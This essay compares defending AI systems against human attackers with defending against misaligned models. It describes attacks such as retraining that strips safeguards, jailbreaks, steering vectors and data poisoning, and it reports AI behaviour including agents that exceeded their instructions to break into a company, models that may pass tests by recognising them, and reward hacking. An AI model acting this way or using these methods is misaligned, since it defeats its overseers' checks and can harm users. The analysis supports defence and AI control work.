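The retraining takes little effort. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that the attacker can get the model to write these examples for him. They work for Concordia AI, which studies AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models.

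The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards. But a skilled team can remove them once and publish the result for everyone else. Running the largest open models takes expensive computers and some expertise, which is a better practical barrier, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to be the main danger at the frontier.

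Attackers who switch to open models also lose some capability. The UK AI Security Institute puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives a gap of several months. A closed model's safeguards can therefore keep an ability away from determined criminals for perhaps half a year, though Rescorla notes that the newest Chinese open models are already competitive on some tasks. In the invented example, if an equally good open model appeared halfway through the year and every attacker switched to it, the filter would prevent $4 million of damage and only break even.

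Half a year can still be valuable if defenders use it. Mozilla had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model and reported finding 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Most software projects get no such head start, and Rescorla expects attackers to outpace defenders for some time. But Mozilla's case shows how a temporary safeguard can lead to a lasting improvement.

Some protection can survive the release of a model's weights. Tse and colleagues think the most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, because retraining can't easily reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. They cite studies in which filtering made models much harder to misuse without reducing their performance on unrelated tasks. Attempts to make a trained model forget such material are less reliable, and researchers have undone some of them by training the model on as few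 as ten unrelated examples. Even with filtering, an attacker can still give the model the missing information.

Z.AI also staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This gives the developer a chance to find problems while it can still withhold the model, which it can't do once the weights are public.

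Closed models can be retrained too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that researchers removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through a service that lets customers train the model on their own examples. But a company that runs such a service can inspect the examples and close the customer's account.

### Crimes that break no safeguard

Most recorded fraud involves no jailbreak, so a company deciding whether to make its model more robust should leave the losses from those cases out of *A* × *L*.

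Rescorla describes a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs after someone imitated his business partner's voice. The underlying problem is that people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. Rescorla recommends better ways to authenticate callers, though he expects no complete solution because fraudsters press their victims to act quickly and outside the usual channels. A bank can still ring a customer back on a known number before it makes a large transfer. This applies the security mindset, because the bank no longer assumes that a voice proves who is speaking. The work of resisting attacks is therefore still necessary, though under this objection much of it falls to banks and telephone companies rather than AI developers.

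In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue more generally that whether an answer is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email may tell someone that a deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The text is harmless by itself, and the model never receives the attachment. To guarantee that a model never helps with phishing, developers would have to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use the output, as with email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

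They allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They made another exception for intimate images of people who haven't consented, but withdrew it because a model can't tell who has consented. They added that refusing to make any nude images can still be worthwhile, but refusing to write any emails can't. This is the break-even condition, since wrong refusals do modest harm for nudes and enormous harm for emails.

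In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept most of this, since they see some use in training models to refuse.

Their example about biological weapons has held up less well since 2024, when they argued that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part was the practical work. The UK AI Security Institute now reports that models outperform experts with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory work, which is some of the help that Narayanan and Kapoor thought a terrorist would need. They are still right that most of a terrorist's questions would look like ordinary biology. For that reason, Rescorla relies mostly on defences in the physical world, such as restricting the necessary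 materials and detecting suspicious orders. But when one successful attack could kill thousands of people, it makes sense to have safeguards in the model as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their main argument applies less strongly to prompt injection. But the best protection against prompt injection is ordinary code, which is also outside the model. Their essay is therefore a good argument against relying on refusals, but not against designing the whole system to withstand attack.

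### Attackers whom researchers imagined

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that researchers were defending against attackers who probably didn't exist. Earlier work had shown that tiny changes to an image, often too small for people to notice, could make a program misidentify it. Dozens of papers then proposed defences in the name of security. In most of them, the attacker received a random image *x* with the correct label *y* and looked for the small change δ that would do most to mislead the program:

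maximise loss(*x* + δ, *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

The loss measures how wrong the program is, and ε limits the size of the change.

Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which someone attacking a real system needed his changes to its input to be imperceptible. A popular example was a criminal who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars don't recognise it. He could more easily knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of AI and works every time. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Real attackers, such as spammers and people who illegally stream boxing matches, make changes as large and obvious as they like.

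AI agents have made this criticism less relevant. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues considered an attack in which an innocent-sounding advertisement orders a voice assistant to buy something. To make the example interesting, they had to assume that the assistant wouldn't confirm the order aloud. The ShadowLeak demonstration against ChatGPT met a similar condition, because the user saw nothing. An attacker who plants instructions in an email can also write whatever works, rather than only make small changes to somebody else's text. Recent tests, such as those by Nasr and colleagues, give attackers that freedom.

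Designers should still consider whether attackers have an easier option than a subtle attack. The Instagram takeovers through Meta's support bot exploited a missing check, so research on subtle attacks wouldn't have helped. Companies should fix gaps like this before they pay for elaborate filters.

### The burden on honest users

In the invented example, the filter stops 1,600 attacks and refuses about 500,000 honest requests, or roughly 310 for every attack. That may be worthwhile if a refusal only means rewording a question, but not if it prevents a hospital's security team from fixing a flaw. The average cost of $2 also doesn't reflect how unevenly the burden falls. Most users would hardly notice the filter, while biologists and security testers might run into it every day.

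Rescorla observes that wrong refusals encourage people to try again with a more persuasive prompt, such as "I will get fired if you don't help". Honest users then sound like jailbreakers, which presumably makes actual jailbreakers harder to spot.

Companies can reduce the burden by applying strict filters only to a few dangerous subjects and by giving verified professionals wider access. They can also restrict what an agent does instead of what it discusses. Having to approve an assistant's email to a stranger is slightly annoying, but the user can see why the assistant stopped and let it continue.

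Extra robustness can also make a system worse at its ordinary job. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a stop-sign detector that resists invisible changes but misses ordinary signs more often. A company should therefore measure how well its product works for honest users before and after it adds a defence.

### Why better alignment doesn't remove the attacker

Even a model with good values may need these defences. West and Aydin suggest in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that better alignment may make a model easier for an attacker to misalign. They reason that training a model to behave well sharpens its distinction between good and bad, and they describe three ways an attacker may be able to reverse that distinction.

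First, an attacker with access to the model's internal numbers can change them as it works. Researchers have found that adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, can shift an answer in a chosen direction:

*v*₊ ≈ *v* + *C*

Here *v* is the model's internal state before a neutral answer, *C* is the steering vector, and *v*₊ is the state that produces, say, a pro-Putin answer. The more cleanly the model separates the two kinds of answer, the better steering should work.

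An attacker without such access can use the prompt, for example by using a long conversation to get the model to play a villain. West and Aydin cite theoretical work suggesting that a long enough prompt can amplify any remaining tendency to misbehave.

In the third method, the attacker rewrites the model's answers without changing the model itself. The attacker asks a well-behaved model to correct thousands of biased statements, then trains a second model on the resulting pairs in reverse, so that it turns fair statements into biased ones.

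This opinion column illustrates the paradox but doesn't measure whether better-aligned models are easier to subvert. The first method mostly threatens open-weight models, because closed ones don't give outsiders the necessary access. The third method can turn a news summary into propaganda, but it can't restore a weapons recipe that the first model left out. FAR.AI's results show that developers can make leading models much harder to jailbreak. Those models have filters as well as training, though, so the results don't test the paradox directly.

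The argument from human attackers depends only on the weaker claim that aligning AI doesn't remove human attackers, which seems clearly true. A thief can still fool a model with excellent values by claiming to be testing a client's network.

### Predictions from cybersecurity

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares jailbreaks with mistakes, common in programs written in languages such as C, that let an attacker overwrite the computer's memory. Decades of patches haven't solved this problem, whereas newer languages such as Rust rule out most of the mistakes. The researchers think patching jailbreaks one at a time will fail in the same way.

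One reason is that developers usually add safety training after the model has learned almost everything else, which leaves gaps. GPT-4o refused when researchers asked in English or in Japanese which tools they would need to break into a car, but it answered when they asked in Japanese for a reply in English. The answer was about damaging a car rather than getting into one, so the example is weaker than it sounds.

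In January 2025 they predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers adopted more principled defences. The prediction held up well for the rest of the year, as Nasr's team and the UK AI Security Institute kept breaking the defences they tested.

The results from July 2026 are more mixed. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about such defences, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. These defences lack the mathematical guarantees that Williams-King and colleagues hope for, so less principled methods have worked better than they expected. But given the automated attack on Anthropic's newer filters, attackers can probably still win, though at greater expense. This fits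 another lesson in Williams-King and colleagues' paper, that defenders have to make attacks more expensive relative to defences.

They also predicted that developers would struggle to keep control of models and to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI found that it had rewarded cheating, which supports this prediction. But that finding concerns the AI's own aims, so it doesn't strengthen the argument based on human attackers.

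Very reliable software is expensive even without AI. Williams-King and colleagues report that NASA spent about $30 million a year, or $75 a line, on a 400,000-line program to reach 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines. That is about four bugs in the whole program, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 at the usual rate. Spending that much per line may be sensible for a spacecraft, but not for most chatbots.

### Which practices human attackers justify

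In his draft for policymakers, Rescorla doesn't expect much from refusals. He calls the safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" and thinks it impractical to stop sophisticated people from misusing AI. He is much stricter about agents, advising designers to treat the model as "maximally malicious" and to limit the damage it can do by restricting its tools and permissions.

Rescorla doesn't claim that models are malicious. Limits on an agent's permissions meant to contain a hostile model also help if the company behind the model is dishonest, an outsider plants instructions, or the model makes a mistake. So even someone who thinks misalignment is impossible has good reason to design those permissions as if the model were hostile. The limits make agents less useful, as Rescorla acknowledges, so they should be tightest where the possible loss is largest.

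| System | Practices that human attackers justify |
|---|---|
| Chatbot with no tools or private data | Basic refusals and routine monitoring of accounts |
| Agent that reads outside text and can spend money or reveal private data | Limits in ordinary code, confirmation of risky actions, and tests by attackers who can adapt |
| Hosted model with dangerous abilities that open models lack | Layered filters, monitoring across accounts, tests by attackers who can adapt, and wider access for verified professionals |
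| Open-weight model near the frontier | Filtered training data, tests of what the model can do after hostile retraining, and staged release |

The case for attack-resistant design is clearest for agents, because the attacker can't get the victim's data from another model and because much of the protection is cheap. For hosted models with dangerous abilities, the case depends on guesses about rare disasters. A safeguard with one chance in 10,000 each year of preventing a $100 billion catastrophe is worth $10 million a year, but only $100,000 a year if the chance is one in a million. Nobody can estimate such chances well, so reasonable people will disagree about how much to spend.

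Human attackers even justify some distrust of training. Rescorla cites an experiment in which 250 planted examples were enough to corrupt a model during training. This gives a developer reason to check where its data comes from and to test for planted behaviour. But human attackers are not a reason to look for aims that nobody planted.

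## How a misaligned AI differs from a human attacker

A misaligned AI would be harder to defend against than a human attacker, mainly because developers rely on the model for much of the defence. Strict limits on an agent's access would still work, but refusal training and account bans would do very little. The ambitious conclusion also seems to require developers to treat training as a contest with an opponent, and the need for that is less clear.

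### Whether training has an opponent

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects the comparison with computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Training is a mathematical procedure that adjusts a model's numbers to improve its score, and it doesn't search for flaws in the developers' methods or change to defeat them. In the comments under the essay, Pope writes that the laws governing training are not "thinking back".

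He illustrates the difference with a 99% success rate. Attackers adapt to a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks, so it will soon block almost none. But a training method that produces an AI with decent values 99% of the time will keep that success rate, because nobody is working to defeat it.

Pope thinks developers could improve on a 99% chance of alignment by training several models and having them check one another. If three models each had an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all three were misaligned would be one in a million (0.01³). But the models would probably share training data, methods and the developers' mistakes. If half of the failures came from a cause shared by all three, the chance would be about 0.5%, or 5,000 times as high.

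Pope concedes that a bad enough failure would make the misaligned AI an adversary. He denies that this possibility makes today's research on training adversarial, since the purpose of that research is to avoid creating an adversary. He also says that a security mindset would be a terrible way to give children good values. A commenter who lives with three small children suggested that he look into childproofing. This is a good answer up to a point, but childproofing changes the house and leaves the child's values alone, so it supports limits on what an AI can reach more than it supports suspicion about how developers train it.

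In the most important reply, a commenter accepts that training is neutral but describes it as a search. Developers choose training data and a way to score the results, and training searches for a program that scores well. The commenter thinks most choices would produce a misaligned system, which would then be a real opponent. Developers therefore need a security mindset when they make these choices, before any opponent exists.

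This reply shows that Pope's point about training doesn't settle the matter. But it assumes both that good choices are rare and that developers are unlikely to find one, and the second doesn't follow from the first. Almost no random piece of metal will open a particular lock, yet a locksmith can cut a key that does, because he can test it. The rarity of good choices is mainly a problem if developers can't tell when they have made a bad one.

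Pope is optimistic here because large models are already good at interpreting what people mean. He cites a study of RoBERTa, an early language model, which at first learned superficial shortcuts from a small set of examples. After more training on ordinary text, it tended to learn the intended grammatical rule instead. This is evidence that models can generalise in the way developers want, though there is little to gain from cheating on a grammar exercise.

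He advises against rewarding an AI for bad actions, so that it doesn't acquire bad aims. He admits this is hard, because developers often use learned scoring rules whose details they don't know. One commenter asked whether he was simply proposing to use the correct scoring rule. OpenAI's experience supports the commenter's doubt, since the company had rewarded its agents for cheating without realising it.

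*Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, warns that alignment won't happen by accident, just as software doesn't have a security feature unless somebody designs one. The comparison is imperfect, because trained models acquire many abilities and habits, good and bad, that nobody designed.

### The argument from learning pressure

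Another argument from the same online forum explains why training might need a security mindset even though nobody is attacking it. It begins with the assumptions behind a developer's belief that a system is safe. For example, he might assume that:

- the training data contains only good behaviour;
- the training method can teach the model only good behaviour;
- his tests would catch any bad behaviour that the model learned anyway.

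If every assumption a developer relies on for safety is true, the system is safe however capable it becomes. But if one is false, a better learner is more likely to pick up whatever the developer thought it couldn't. The developer would then be safer with a less capable system, just as someone facing an opponent is safer if the opponent is less capable.

Suppose developers train a model to write programs, rewarding speed and penalising security flaws. The model writes a fast program with a flaw they can't detect, so they give it a high score. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs with undetectable flaws, even though nobody intended this and even if the model never had that goal.

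A simple condition shows when training will favour such a shortcut:

*g* > *q* × *P*

Here *g* is the reward the model gains from the shortcut, *q* is the chance that the developers notice the flaw, and *P* is the penalty if they do. If a shortcut adds 5 points and the penalty is 50, training favours the shortcut whenever developers catch fewer than 10% of the flaws. More advanced programs are harder to check, so *q* may fall as the flaws become more dangerous. Raising the penalty doesn't help with flaws that developers never detect.

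According to MIRI's 2017 dialogue, strange states are much harder to avoid when something selects for them "in a correlated way". This training does that by rewarding every undetected flaw.

One reader objected that a false assumption can cause a disaster in a system that understands nothing, such as a nuclear reactor, and that an intelligent system could discover a false assumption and do nothing about it. The person who proposed the argument replied that it concerns assumptions about learning itself. For instance, a developer might assume that training a model to predict text won't teach it to make long-term plans.

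With this reply, the argument holds only for assumptions of this kind, where a developer's mistakes do become more damaging as systems become more capable. It doesn't show how many of the developer's assumptions are false, or that whatever the model learns will be harmful. A student who finds out where the teacher keeps the exam answers may not steal them. To cause harm, the model also needs a reason to use what it knows, and rewards are the most obvious source of one.

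So the argument supports applying only part of the security mindset to training. Developers have good reason to distrust untested assumptions about what a model will learn, and more reason as models improve, but they don't need to treat training as an adversary.

### An opponent inside the system

Everyone in the exchange agrees that a misaligned model would be an opponent, but it would be a different kind of opponent from a hacker.

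A hacker usually starts outside and has to trick the model or break into the network. A misaligned agent starts with whatever accounts, tools and data the company has given it, so it is more like a dishonest employee. The inside position also helps the company, which can record every command the agent runs, read its written reasoning and examine its internal numbers. The company can also put the same model in the same situation a thousand times to see how often it misbehaves, which it could not do with a human employee.

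Defenders learn a lot from human attackers because people attack often and the results are usually easy to judge, as in the public contest to break Anthropic's filters. Pope notes that alignment researchers rarely get such clear results. For example, someone on the forum built a small artificial case in which training produced a flaw that reinforced itself. Two and a half years later, somebody else enlarged the case from 16 dimensions to 1,000 and got very different results, and people disagreed about what they meant for real models.

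A misaligned AI might also make very few serious attempts. Suppose that a company has released ten models and none has caused a disaster. If each model had the same independent chance of causing one, the record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only chances above about 26%:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Even that assumes the next model will resemble the last ten, but companies build new models to be more capable. Smaller failures can give better warning, as those at OpenAI could have before the attack on Hugging Face.

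Punishment also works differently. Some thieves fear prison, and a hacker who loses his account has to spend time and money on a new one. A model has no account to lose, and we have little reason to expect it to fear the law. The company can shut it down or retrain it, which is more effective than a ban because it stops every copy the company controls. But a shutdown also takes the model away from every honest user, which a ban does not, so the company has a strong incentive to wait for more evidence. Depending on a misaligned model's aims, the prospect of a shutdown might make it behave well or merely give it a reason to hide.

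A misaligned AI's goals are also harder to predict. Most thieves want money or something they can sell, so a bank knows to guard its payment system especially closely. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would break into a company to learn how a test was scored, and then leave most of its customers' data alone. A company that doesn't know what its opponent wants has to limit each kind of access according to the damage it could do, rather than its value to a thief.

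Human criminals have to find accomplices and trust them. Copies of one model start with the same training, so they are likely to share the same faults. If 1% of a company's million employees are dishonest, it has about 10,000 dishonest employees, scattered among honest colleagues who may report them. If the company instead runs a million copies of a model that had a 1% chance of coming out misaligned, the expected number of misaligned copies is also 10,000, but there is a 99% chance that none are misaligned and a 1% chance that all of them are.

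| | Expected number | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest employees | 10,000 | Nearly always about 10,000 |
| Misaligned copies | 10,000 | None (99% chance) or all 1,000,000 (1% chance) |

This example exaggerates the contrast, because copies with different tasks and conversations behave differently. A few of OpenAI's agents, for instance, refused to join the attack. Shared faults also give the defender one advantage, because studying one misaligned copy could reveal what is wrong with all of them.

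Finally, a misaligned model takes the developers' tests itself, while a human attacker who has corrupted some of its training data does not. If the model can recognise a test, it may behave well until the test is over, and a pass is then weak evidence that it is aligned. Suppose that developers think a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass their test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is misaligned to about 2%. If it would pass 90% of the time because it recognises the test, a pass lowers that chance only to about 9%.

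A model might also influence its own training, since its behaviour during training determines what developers reward. Pope doubts that training will produce a model that deliberately steers the process towards its own ends, partly because he thinks it would have few ways to do so. In the comments he adds that self-reinforcing loops depend on a model's ability to affect the data it later learns from, and that overseers can observe this data. This is reassuring about a model that learns from a fixed collection of text. Agents that learn from the results of their own actions have more influence over their data, and observing it helps only if someone understands it.

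### Losing the model as an ally

The biggest difference is that an aligned model helps defend itself and its users against a human attacker. In the Mexican case, Claude's objections slowed the hackers down but didn't stop them.

Pope thinks models can do more of this. He argues that people aren't perfectly robust either, since extreme pain or exhaustion could make almost anyone behave badly. But decent people try to stay out of situations that would corrupt them, and an AI could do the same. He tested the idea on GPT-4 with an invented hospital scenario involving cameras. About 20% of the time, the model replied that it couldn't control the cameras. In the remaining cases, it almost always offered to alert the staff, and about half the time it chose to turn the cameras off. These are only GPT-4's answers to a story that Pope adjusted to get a useful response, so they are weak evidence about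 what a model would do in a real attack. Still, the goal is sensible, and a model that tries to resist manipulation would be valuable even if it sometimes failed.

Developers also use models to filter messages, grade answers and review what other models have done. METR and Redwood's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face attack, although some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Using models this way makes sense against a human attacker, because the reviewing model has no stake in the result, but much less sense if the reviewer might share the aims of the model it reviews.

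Suppose that a model's refusals miss 20% of harmful requests, a separate filter misses 10% of what remains, and a second copy of the model reviews the rest and misses 10%. If these layers fail independently, the share of a human attacker's requests that gets through is:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2%

If the model itself is the opponent, its refusals and its reviews may both be useless. In that case only the filter still works, and 10% of the harmful actions get through, 50 times as many as when the refusals and reviews work too. If the filter is another copy of the model, it may also be useless.

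This difference matters most because it can undermine several defences at once, including the ones that would reveal the problem. Companies can adapt to the other differences by protecting everything valuable when an opponent's motives are unknown, and by relying more on restricting access when it can't be deterred. But they have to know which defences they can still trust. A company can depend less on any one model by using people, ordinary code or another developer's models as reviewers, though people are slow and models from different developers may have learned similar faults from similar data.

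### Five protections against each opponent

The same protections can therefore be worth very different amounts against the two opponents.

| Protection | Against a human attacker | Against a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Useful, though skilled attackers can get past it | Almost useless, because the model enforces it |
| Input and output filters | Make attacks slower and more expensive | Some use, if the filter is independent and checks actions as well as text |
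| Account bans | Remove known attackers, who may return | No direct use, though the company can shut the model down |
| Least privilege | Limits the damage when other protections fail | Keeps most of its force, if the model can't change the limits |
| Adaptive red-teaming | Finds weaknesses that attackers would exploit | Good for testing the limits, weaker for testing the model's aims |

Refusal training does little against a misaligned AI because the AI may do harm that no user requested. It would still have some indirect value if a misaligned agent needed help from another company's chatbot, because the agent would then be in the position of a human attacker and the chatbot might refuse.

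Input filters lose most of their value when the user is innocent and the danger comes from the model. An output filter could still stop a misaligned model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. It would probably miss a model copying a database, because the command might look like routine maintenance. To catch that, a company would have to check the model's actions against its assigned task.

Least privilege works best because it depends least on the opponent's identity or goals. But a misaligned agent will use every permission it has, and some tasks require broad permissions. The protection also disappears if the agent writes or maintains the code that enforces its limits, so someone else has to control that code.

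Red-teaming is still partly useful against a misaligned AI. People can try to break out of an agent's restricted environment, or tell a capable model to try, and fix the weaknesses they find. The results are weaker evidence about whether the model would try to break out without being told to. Human red-teamers can find inputs that provoke bad behaviour, but a model with its own aims might behave well during the tests without being prompted to.

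### Where companies and researchers draw the line

Google DeepMind's technical plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), separates risks by who, if anyone, means harm. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The plan has four categories:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately has the AI do something harmful, against the developer's intent.
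- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without knowing it.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

Whether an AI acted knowingly helps distinguish mistakes from misalignment in the 2026 cases. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database probably made a mistake, because it apparently thought it was working on a test system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are closer to misalignment, since many of them wrote that they were exceeding their instructions.

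The company's plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. The company expects severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely, because ordinary engineering practices such as testing work well when there is no adversary. This reasoning groups misaligned AIs with human attackers as adversaries, but the company handles the two differently. For misuse, it tests whether a model is capable of serious harm and, if so, adds security and restricts how people can use it. For misalignment, it starts with good oversight of what the AI does.

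Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resisting intentional attacks. They put misaligned objectives under safety, along with software bugs and biased data. To illustrate the difference, they use the example of Alice sending a message to Bob. Alice can detect accidental corruption by adding a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. But an attacker, Eve, could alter the message and recalculate the checksum, so to detect tampering Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

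Their checksum example suggests that misalignment is in the wrong category. A 32-bit checksum misses random corruption about once in 4 billion times (2⁻³²), but it misses every change Eve makes if she recalculates the checksum. A misaligned AI that knows how its developers check its work may be able to do the same. Cryptography alone wouldn't solve the problem either, because a secret key shows that a message came from Alice unchanged, but not that Alice is honest. A misaligned AI inside the company is more like a dishonest Alice than like Eve.

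Lin and colleagues are right that a system can become misaligned without anyone intending harm. Their categories help developers find where a fault came from, which they need to know to fix the training. For choosing a defence, it matters more whether the source of the danger responds to the defences, and a misaligned AI might do so even though no person meant it to. Lin and colleagues already include malicious insiders among the possible adversaries in security, and adding an AI would be a small step.

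Google DeepMind took roughly that step in June 2026, when it published an "AI Control Roadmap" for its own agents. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the company treats agents more like potential insider threats than software tools. It plans for agents that might avoid monitoring, misuse their access or quietly sabotage their work. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* adds that the company grants agents permissions gradually, as it verifies their behaviour.

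DeepMind also analysed a million coding tasks and found that most of the flagged problems came from overzealous agents with no malicious intent. This is fairly good news, and it is consistent with the PocketOS case. But monitors may detect overzealous agents more easily than deceptive ones. Suppose agents cause 900 problems by trying too hard and 100 by deliberate deception. If monitors catch 90% of the overzealous cases and 10% of the deceptive ones, they will flag 820 problems, and 99% of those will be overzealous. DeepMind's finding is therefore weaker evidence about the problems its monitors miss than about those they catch.

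#### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

Richard Ngo goes further in a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which draws on research he did at OpenAI, and proposes that researchers stop dividing risks into misuse and misalignment. He argues that as AIs become agents, criminals will misuse them by telling them to carry out tasks on their own. Apart from the initial instruction, the AI's behavior may look the same as if it had decided to do the task itself.

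He thinks much of the technical work overlaps too. A company that can monitor its users already has much of what it needs to monitor its agents. Looking for a model that will suddenly change its behaviour resembles looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted. A secret message that one AI uses to get another to misbehave is much like a jailbreak, except that people usually write jailbreaks.

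Ngo argues that, for governance, who the actor is often matters more than whether it is human. He says states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss these weapons as a danger from terrorists. The danger from terrorists is a reason to restrict open models. But states will have powerful AI whether or not companies publish their models, so someone who worries mainly about states might want more open models to help with defence. Likewise, a misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that an army uses throughout its forces.

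Ngo suggests that researchers think instead about a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders may not know whether the people or the AIs are in charge, and he thinks they usually won't need to. He also hopes this concept will stop AI safety from splitting into one camp that fears small groups with powerful AI and another that fears governments and large companies.

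His case is convincing for protections such as least privilege, which don't depend on who the opponent is. But the definition is too narrow. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get a passing score and, as far as anyone knows, weren't seeking power.

The distinction also affects how a company should respond. When a user misuses an aligned model, closing the user's account may end the problem, and the model can help identify others doing the same. If the model itself is misaligned, closing the account leaves it running and may punish an innocent user. The company has to investigate the model and its training without relying on the model's help.

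Reducing misuse and reducing misalignment can call for opposite changes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that faithfully does what its user wants is safer with an honest user but more dangerous with a terrorist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment methods could avoid this in principle, and they recommend robustness, controls on AI systems and good governance to reduce the danger. If a company treated misuse and misalignment as a single risk, it could make its model more obedient, see less misbehaviour in its tests, and overlook how much more useful the model had become to criminals.
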